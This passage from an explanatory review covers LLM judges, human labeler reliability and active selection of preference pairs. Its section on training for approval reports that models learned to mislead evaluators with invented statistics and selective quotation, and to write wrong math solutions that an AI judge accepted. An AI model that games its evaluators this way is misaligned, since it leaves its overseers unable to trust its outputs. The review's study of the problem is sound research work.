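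Comparing AI judges with human readers is a stricter test. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a study in which people and an AI judge rated 100 stories by human writers and 100 by five language models. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written it.

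| | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People's scores for the two groups did not differ reliably on any of these four qualities. The AI judge scored the AI stories higher on all four and gave every AI story full marks for creativity and originality. Because the AI stories came from five different models, this looks more like a preference for AI writing in general than a preference for the judge's own writing.

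Among the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise were unrelated to people's (a rank correlation of 0.01). The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest. Scores so close to the maximum vary little, which limits correlation, and a judge that had to choose between two stories might do better. The study also tested only one judge.

The same judge tended to give lower scores to stories with higher perplexity, meaning those it found harder to predict. This held for all eleven qualities, most clearly for originality and novelty. But if the human stories were also less predictable, as they usually are, the pattern may partly reflect the judge's preference for AI writing. People also gave somewhat lower scores to high-perplexity stories, so some of those stories may have been worse. Tutone and colleagues suggest that disjointed writing may explain the human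 ratings.

### Grading proofs with and without a reference

Mathematical proofs are a better test of accuracy, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three AI models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. Six AI judges graded the same proofs, either with no help or with a reference solution and a marking scheme that listed the steps worth points.

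| Judge | Average error without help | Average error with help | Within one point of experts, without help | Within one point of experts, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.01 | 50% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.63 | 37% | 63% |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.76 | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.73 | 34% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 | 32% | 40% |

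The average error is the judge's grade minus the experts' grade, so a positive error means the judge was too generous. Without help, every judge was too generous. Stronger judges were less generous, but even the best two gave about one point too many on average. For comparison, when two experts graded the same proof, their grades were within one point 87.5% of the time.

Some errors ran in the other direction, which the averages don't show. Without help, o3 gave weak proofs (0 to 2 points) about 1.7 points too many, and it gave strong proofs (5 to 7 points) about 0.8 points less than it did with help. Its grades therefore bunched toward the middle, and a 5-point difference between a weak proof and a strong one would shrink to about 2.5 points. A judge like this would usually still rank the two proofs correctly, but random errors would reverse the order more often, and the reward model would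 learn too small a difference.

A reference solution may also cause problems when a proof takes an unexpected route. Ma and colleagues told the experts to give full credit to valid alternatives, and compared two instructions for the judges. One allowed them to match an alternative argument to the steps in the marking scheme, and the other told them to follow the scheme strictly and penalize any departure from it. The flexible instruction worked better for o3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were more accurate with the strict one. Apparently only o3, the strongest of the three, could use the flexible instruction without becoming too generous.

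Strict grading reduces a weaker judge's errors on average, but it does so by penalizing departures from the expected solution, which original proofs contain. Most proofs in the set may have followed a standard approach, so the average could improve even if original proofs were graded less accurately.

The researchers also read 50 of the cases in which their best system, which combines several runs of o3, differed from the experts by at least two points in some of its runs. The system gave too little credit to correct proofs with an early slip, counted single flaws twice and demanded justification for trivial steps. It gave too much credit to proofs that relied on false claims but used sophisticated machinery or followed the structure of the marking scheme, so an unfamiliar technique can raise a bad proof's score as well as lower a good one's.

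Some of the judges' accuracy with help is probably specific to this setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, and the experts graded with the same schemes the judges later received. o3 was less accurate with a newly generated scheme. The experts could also see an AI judge's assessment while they graded, which may have pulled their grades toward it.

### Flawed proofs that pass

Somewhat newer AI judges were also generous when grading university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory. Seven AI judges graded the same proofs using detailed criteria for each problem. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and the experts passed 68% of the proofs.

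The table below shows three of the judges. Experts failed the "flawed" proofs and passed the "sound" ones. The last column and the shares of sound proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick failed are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Same verdict as experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | 38% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 40% | 12% | 79% |
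| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 75% | 2% | 74% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly canceled out. A judge that passed every proof would have agreed with the experts 68% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did little better.

These error rates matter less for comparisons than they may seem to. Suppose that GPT-5.2 Pro grades one sound and one flawed proof of the same theorem, and that its errors on the two are independent. It would pass only the sound proof 57% of the time, pass only the flawed one 3% of the time, and give both the same verdict the other 40% of the time. If a collection process broke these ties at random, the label would be right 77% of the time. In this setting, the model's generous grading mostly loses information and rarely reverses a preference.

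The direction of the errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object from scratch, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored proofs 0.36 and 0.30 points higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 points lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that experts accept a standard calculation with some steps left out, while the judges mark it down. If this is right, the judges treated a normal way of writing for specialists as a mistake.

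Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), so appearance may have played a role. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect. More specific criteria, which penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them, hardly changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts' (a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.69). Detailed instructions may therefore do little to improve a judge that already applies its own standard of rigor.

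The two proof studies had different results on self-preference. In the study of competition proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 1.42 points too high and o3's almost correctly, while o3 did not favor itself. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for a judge's own model family after adjusting for the experts' grades. Together with the results for code, these results suggest that self-preference depends heavily on the judge and the task.

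Experts still come out ahead in more recent work. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test proofs by inserting errors worth a chosen number of points into correct solutions to six competition problems. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily. None of the 20 AI models tested agreed with the correct grades that closely.

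However, every proof in that set started out as a reference solution, so the test measures whether judges notice a hidden error in a standard argument, not whether they accept a valid but unexpected one. The competition and university proofs include both standard and unusual methods, but those studies were not designed to compare the two. They show that judges make large errors in both directions on difficult proofs, and only suggest that unfamiliar methods are one of the causes. Their judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well make fewer of these errors.

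### Choosing between research proposals

Research ideas have no reference solution, and good ones often depart from what others have tried. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model chooses between two proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' choice in 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that people would match it 77% of the time.

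This gap persists in stronger models. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

With only 92 pairs, the results do not show that judges are getting worse. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the best model in the original test may have been only slightly better than chance. Likewise, a model would have to score below about 40% before we could be confident that it was doing worse than chance, which would be evidence of bias and not just noise.

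Matching the experts also does not guarantee accuracy, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. The human estimate of 77% suggests that many pairs were close or that experts have different priorities, so some of the models' misses were probably near-ties. But near-ties do not explain why the models did so much worse than people, because they should be harder for people too.

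## What happens when a response is beyond what the labeler can check?

A labeler who can't check a response, like the one who doesn't follow South African politics, has to rely on signs such as length and a confident tone. These signs are useful as long as good responses show them more often than bad ones. Training a model for labelers' approval weakens the connection between these signs and quality, because it rewards responses that look correct whether or not they are.

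Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and labelers accept 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong responses more persuasive, so labelers accept 70% of them, but it doesn't make any more responses correct.

| | 30% of wrong responses accepted | 70% of wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All responses accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Accepted responses that are correct | 75% | 56% |
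| The same, if a majority of 11 labelers decides | 93% | 52% |

Approval rises from 60% to 80%, so a developer who looks only at approval would conclude that the model had improved. The last row, which assumes that labelers err independently, shows how this problem differs from ordinary noise. Extra labels help a lot in the first case but make matters slightly worse in the second, because most labelers accept a typical wrong response. Requiring nine votes out of 11 would raise the 52% to 74%, but to choose that cutoff, a developer would need to know roughly how persuasive the wrong responses were.

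### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied one of these signs. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves for comparison.

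Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every kind of response, but they missed more in assertive ones. They also marked more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but crowdworker bias seems the more likely explanation for the difference.

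First impressions probably affect labelers' judgments. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these responses, even though the mismatch should have affected only their relevance, not whether their facts were true. Ratings of overall quality also correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, although that correlation alone can't establish whether confident wording raised the ratings or better responses sounded more confident.

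### Training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong responses harder to catch. The researchers used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. People then judged responses from before and after training without being told which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes per response and access to the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests.

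| Task and source of reward | Evaluator error, before | Evaluator error, after | Wrong responses accepted, before | Wrong responses accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

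Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first setting, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They seem to have tried at least as hard after training, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs.

The wrong answers about passages looked more ordinary after training. The untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or gave irrelevant evidence. The trained model kept its arguments consistent and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotation. A filter for odd-looking text would probably miss these responses and remove the clumsier ones, which labelers were more likely to catch anyway. The trained model's programs were denser and harder to read, which a filter might detect, but they avoided the mistakes that students looked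 for first and could pass all their tests. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

But these results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the passages were cut to about a tenth of their usual length during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the resulting examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the passage. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems in the Chatbot Arena setting and switched to a newer model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to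 72%. They did not repeat the human study.

Wen and colleagues responded to the critique in a reply published with its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say that cutting long inputs is common in practice and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person who has no time to check a long source.

The critique doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training. But a model that isn't given the relevant part of a passage can't learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was almost all that training could improve. The question-answering results show how badly evaluation can fail when nothing in the process can check an answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The programming results are probably more reliable. Training also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but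 Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and related problems explained most of the effect.

In a newer experiment, the judge had all the information it needed, but it was an AI instead of a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. During training, only the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged correctness, and it saw the whole problem and the whole solution. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Approval can therefore rise while accuracy falls, even when the judge has everything it needs to check the answer.

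### Research ideas before and after the work

Labelers can also misjudge responses from a model that was not trained to win their approval. The grant competition described above could not show whether evaluators had underrated novel proposals, because nobody knew which projects would succeed. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) went further by having researchers carry out proposed ideas.

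Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea for improving how people prompt language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Experts had rated the ideas beforehand, and 58 experts rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores run from 1 to 10.

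| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On average, labels based on the written ideas would have favored the AI ideas, while labels based on the results would have slightly favored the human ones. That slight human advantage could be due to chance, because there were only 43 projects. There is much stronger evidence that scores dropped more for the AI ideas, which happened on all four measures used in both rounds of review.

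Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that a method would work. They rarely noticed problems that became obvious later, such as missing comparisons with existing methods or high computing costs. Some of the drop came from changes during the work. For example, six AI ideas called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. But the AI ideas still lost significantly more when Si and colleagues left these six out.

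The reviewers were experts in the field, so the main thing they lacked was the results. A more knowledgeable labeler can catch more errors in a proof, but expertise helps less when the quality of a response depends on something that hasn't happened yet. The study covers only one kind of research and one older model, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere.

### What active selection adds

Active selection could help by exposing persuasive wrong responses early. As the Pong example showed, labels collected in advance don't cover what a model later learns to do. A selection rule that targets gaps in the training data would send some persuasive wrong responses to labelers in every round. If labelers reject them, the reward model learns to score them lower before the language model learns to produce them in large numbers.

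The same rule could do harm if labelers accept these responses. A random batch might contain only a few of them, but a batch chosen to fill gaps in the training data could contain many, and most of their labels would be wrong. The damage could also be hard to undo. Once an ensemble has trained on enough of these wrong labels, its members will all score such responses highly, so their estimated uncertainty will fall and the rule will stop selecting the responses that might have revealed the mistake.

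Both arguments assume that the rule selects these responses. A fluent wrong answer may resemble many good answers in the training data, and the reward model may give it a high score with little uncertainty. A rule like InfoMax would pass over it, while an upper confidence bound rule, which favors high scores, would be more likely to select it.

Two studies directly measured how accurate people are on items a model is unsure about, though neither used preference pairs. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks, including graduate-level science questions, reading long texts and detecting deception.

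| | People, all items | People, items the AI was least sure of | AI, all items | AI, items it was least sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 71.3% | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 43.5–49.9% | 28.4% | 68.9% | 37.7% |

The range for people in the second study runs from individual accuracy to majority-vote accuracy. The uncertain items in that study included more of the hardest puzzles, but this explains only about 4 points of the drop in accuracy, by a rough calculation. People were therefore clearly less accurate on the items that would be selected based on a model's uncertainty.

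The value of the labels also depends on how accurate the model is without them. People were more accurate than the AI on the uncertain facts, so their labels could still correct it. On the uncertain questions in the second study, people were less accurate than the AI, and training on their answers might well have made it worse. The size of the drop could be quite different in preference collection, because a reward model's uncertainty about preference pairs may behave differently from an AI's confidence in its own answers. But the comparison suggests that showing labelers difficult responses early is justified only where they can still tell good responses from bad ones, possibly with help.

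### Help that gives an answer

For the questions where an AI's confidence was lowest, Xu and colleagues helped participants by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI answered correctly.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of help in a larger study with 416 people and 3,957 questions. One showed three possible answers in random order, without the AI's confidence. The other split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers the AI was sure of, and left the rest to the person.

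| Change in human accuracy | AI alone was right | AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (could be chance) |
| Three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Smaller questions (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

In the larger study, people who saw three possible answers correctly answered 20.6% of the questions that the AI had missed, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.7% with this help and 62.5% without it, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The way people were assigned to conditions does not establish that the help caused the difference, but the pattern was similar for both kinds of help.

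People often missed the right answer even when it was among the options. Shi and colleagues looked at cases in which the AI's top answer was wrong but another option was correct. Among people who picked one of the options, only 11% chose the correct one on a test of detecting lies, and 16% on a test about values.

In active collection, a model that helps labelers will be wrong unusually often on the selected pairs if it has the same knowledge gaps as the reward model.

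Splitting up a question works better on some tasks than on others. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search. It lowered accuracy by 42 points on graduate-level science and made no difference on detecting deception. These figures are very imprecise because each comes from about 30 questions or fewer. Splitting didn't help detect deception because the AI asked the wrong questions. For instance, it split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and never asked whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

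### Help that gives evidence or an objection

People seem to do better when AI assistance gives them something to check. Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of a fact-checking assistant and found that people relied too much on those that showed the AI's verdict and confidence. A version that showed only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong.

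Using the AI's answers where it was confident and people's answers elsewhere gave an overall accuracy of 89.3% when people worked alone and 91.3% when they had the evidence. Since the AI's share of the answers stayed the same, this implies that evidence raised people's accuracy on the sentences where the AI was not confident from 71% to about 85%. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, perhaps because they got better at finding evidence themselves.

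*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar gain for court filings, where an assistant that cited its sources raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 points. But the reviewers were right about 88% of the time without it, so they could judge most of these cases on their own.

Another approach is to show people arguments for both answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to an early OpenAI model that was right on three-quarters of the questions. They were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always accepted its answer. Participants were more accurate when the model was wrong if they had first read arguments for both answers, but their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. In a second study,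 doing their own research online made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reports a clearer gain from a full debate. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change reliably when participants heard from only one side (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

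The starting figure was below 50% partly because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs about each topic. The debate condition had about 90 people, so the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Groups did somewhat better, reaching 65.3% when Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's confidence. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

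Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without a critic that could object. With the critic, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings, but the critic had no effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairings.

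Critics can also help during training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. The model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training on the known answers.

However, the critic was also trained to win the judge's approval. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long ones. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which kept the judge accurate but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

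## Do unreliable labels cancel the benefit of active selection?

Active selection pays off only if the chosen pairs are useful enough to make up for any extra errors in their labels. Information theory gives a rough exchange rate. Suppose that either response in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, and that the labeler picks the better one with probability p. The label then provides

1 − H(p)

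bits, where H is the entropy formula from least-confident sampling. That comes to 0.53 bits at an accuracy of 90%, 0.19 bits at 75% and 0.03 bits at 60%. A pair that people label with 60% accuracy therefore has to be about 6.5 times as useful as one they label with 75% accuracy, just to break even.

The value falls this quickly because, near 50%, it is roughly proportional to the square of the labeler's margin over guessing. A labeler who is right 75% of the time has a margin of 25 points, which is 2.5 times the 10-point margin of a labeler who is right 60% of the time, so each label is worth about 6.25 times as much. Voting is an expensive fix, since it takes a majority vote of 11 independent labelers at 60% to match one labeler at 75%.

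Smaller drops in labeler accuracy are easier to make up for. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study were right about 81% of the time on all sentences and 71% of the time on those the AI was least sure of. At those rates, an uncertain sentence would have to be about twice as useful as a typical one to make up for its less reliable label.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and that the algorithm is given the true error rate. Bias does more harm than the formula predicts. A labeler who is right 40% of the time also provides 0.03 bits, but only to someone who knows to reverse the labels.

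### Questions with no answer to find

Near-ties can waste labels even if nobody makes a mistake. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) analyzes this problem for yes-or-no classification. For each item, the learner keeps a range of plausible values for the probability that the label is "yes". A learner guided by uncertainty requests a label whenever this range includes 50%, because either answer could still be the more likely one.

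The learner stops collecting labels once the range excludes 50%. If the true probability is 60%, this happens when the range shrinks to something like 55% to 65%. If the true probability is exactly 50%, the range keeps shrinking but always includes 50%, so the learner never stops. Zhu and Nowak call this noise-seeking. The labels are wasted because either prediction would be right half the time.

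Probabilities close to 50% are almost as bad. Telling 50% + ε from 50% − ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, which is about 100 labels when ε is 10 percentage points and 10,000 when it is one point. Zhu and Nowak prove that for any sufficiently large number of labels B, there is a problem on which every learner of this type has an expected excess error of at least the order of 1/B, because the learner uses too many labels on items that don't matter.

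Their solution is to let the trained classifier decline to answer, with a penalty slightly below that of guessing. A guess on a 50-50 item counts as half an error on average, while declining counts as 0.5 − γ, or 0.49 when γ is 0.01. Once the whole range of plausible probabilities for an item lies between 49% and 51%, the learner declines and stops requesting labels. The number of labels then grows with powers of the logarithm of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε². The learner declines only when the true probability is that close to 50%, so it never declines easy items. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, extends the approach to neural networks.

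The number of labels needed still grows with 1/γ², so a very narrow band around 50% requires many labels. Preference collection could probably use a wide band. With γ at 0.1, the learner would stop querying a pair once it had enough labels to conclude that the rewards differed by less than about 0.4, which is too little to matter much in training.

Abstention helps less with unfamiliar responses. If labelers guess on such a pair, the learner declines as if it were a near-tie. If 80% of them pick the familiar response, the range soon excludes 50% and the learner settles on that response, right or wrong. The theory counts neither case as a failure, because it defines the right answer as the one that labelers give more often. (Letting the labelers themselves decline is a separate measure.)

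### When errors cluster on hard cases

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) simulated an active learner whose labelers make more mistakes on the items it tends to select. A simple model classified tumors as malignant or benign, banknotes as forged or genuine, or telescope events as gamma rays or background. Each run began with 20 correct labels, then added labels for 100 more items chosen at random or by least-confident sampling. Uy introduced errors into up to 30% of the remaining labels, either evenly or more often near the boundary between the two classes.

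With correct labels, active selection raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the whole run. On the tumor data, this advantage shrank more when errors clustered on hard cases than when they were spread evenly, by about 0.8 to 1.3 points at six of the eight error rates. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference between the two error patterns. Averaged over a run, active selection never fell behind random choice on any dataset, even with 30% of labels wrong.

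Uy also tested whether an error on a hard case does more damage than an error elsewhere. After matching the share of wrong labels the learner received, Uy found no reliable evidence that it does. On the telescope data, clustered errors seemed to do less damage. If preference pairs behave similarly, a developer should worry more about how many bad labels a selection rule attracts than about where they fall.

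These results are encouraging for near-ties but provide little evidence about bias. Uy capped the chance of an error at 45%, so every label was more likely to be right than wrong. The hard items were those that were ambiguous according to a reference model, and the simulation included nothing like a fluent response with a serious flaw that most labelers miss.

The benefit was also modest to begin with. On the tumor data with correct labels, it peaked at 2.5 points after 35 labels and fell to 0.3 points after 400. On the telescope data, active selection improved the average accuracy across the two classes, but the resulting model detected fewer gamma rays at every fixed false-alarm rate (9 points fewer at 10%). A developer could thus reach opposite conclusions about the same labels depending on the metric used.

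Tests with real labelers are scarce. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) notes that the earlier methods it reviews for imperfect labelers simulated those labelers with machine learning models. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) states that highly uncertain items typically have noisier labels, and proposes to maximize information gain while limiting noise. But in its test, real workers had supplied only 9.6% of the possible labels, and a statistical model of their errors filled in the rest.

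*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowdsourced human preferences for simulated control tasks. None of the methods it tested did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones. Unreliable labels may not be the reason, because no method learned the human preferences well from either kind of comparison. Even with error-free labels, the paper's own method looked worse overall with one of the active selection rules than with random selection, mainly because of two of the 12 tasks.

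### Two earlier failures

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test with a language model and real human preferences. They trained a small reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 pairs at random and picked the one its rule ranked highest, for a total of 4,096 pairs. They tried least-confident sampling, a version of Thompson sampling, and a rule that picks the pairs an ensemble disagrees on most. None did significantly better than random choice.

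Gleave and Irving suspected that least-confident sampling had selected pairs with noisy labels, because human choices between some summaries were close to random. But the two ensemble rules should have avoided this problem, and they did no better. To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. The ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors poorly. Their rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation. Gleave and Irving think the members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model.

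Even a perfect selection rule could hardly have produced a dramatic improvement. A reward model of the same size trained on all of the roughly 93,000 comparisons matched people's choices only 62% of the time, and one three times as large reached 65%. The rules also had to choose from existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving point out that creating new pairs might have been more informative. A similar ensemble method had worked better for Christiano and colleagues, who saved labels in about three-quarters of their robotics and Atari tasks.

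Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods on models that answer questions about photographs in *Mind Your Outliers!* Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse. The researchers then measured how confident a model was in the correct answer to each question throughout training. On 25% to 30% of the questions, its confidence stayed low, so it was not learning from them.

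Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 such questions from each of the two large datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. Some were about writing in the picture, such as the first word on a black car, which these models could not read. Others needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, or were too vague to have one answer ("what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things). The selection methods picked these questions early because the models stayed uncertain about them. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly questions of this kind, active selection needed a third to a half as many labels as random choice.

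Labeling errors were too rare to explain the result. A correct label on a question that the model can't learn from helps about as little as a random label, so active selection can fail even with excellent labelers. Current models can read signs and know much more about the world, so the same groups would probably not cause problems today, but a pool of preference pairs could contain other problematic groups. The method for finding such groups needed labels for the entire pool, so it is useful for diagnosis but not for saving labels.

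### Opposite results in 2026

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization. The model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and an AI judge labeled the chosen pairs. The active rule picked the prompts on which the model's own responses were least predictable to it, then the response pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the same judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

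Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection. In the published results, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six judged by a GPT-5 model. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, a model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, while one trained on actively chosen pairs did so 49.0% of the time and so showed no improvement.

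Active selection prevented some large losses in capability. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless using random pairs, some runs ruined the model, and its scores on standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges. With actively chosen pairs, the scores barely changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection might stabilize fragile models, but the evidence is mixed. On general instructions with a different judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method, and one Llama model lost 9 points only with active selection.

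A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with the active rule as with random choice (181 seconds versus 9). The cost of three minutes of computing may be trivial compared with a specialist's fee, but not compared with the price of an AI judge's verdict.

Melikidze and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. Their rules that seek large differences in quality matched or beat random choice with about one-sixth of the data. The table shows each method's gain over the starting model, in percentage points, when it used the full set of prompts. They consider differences of at least 0.8 points for language models and 2 points for reward models significant.

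| Selection method | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| A large model's response paired with a small model's, no labels | +13.7 | +10.0 |

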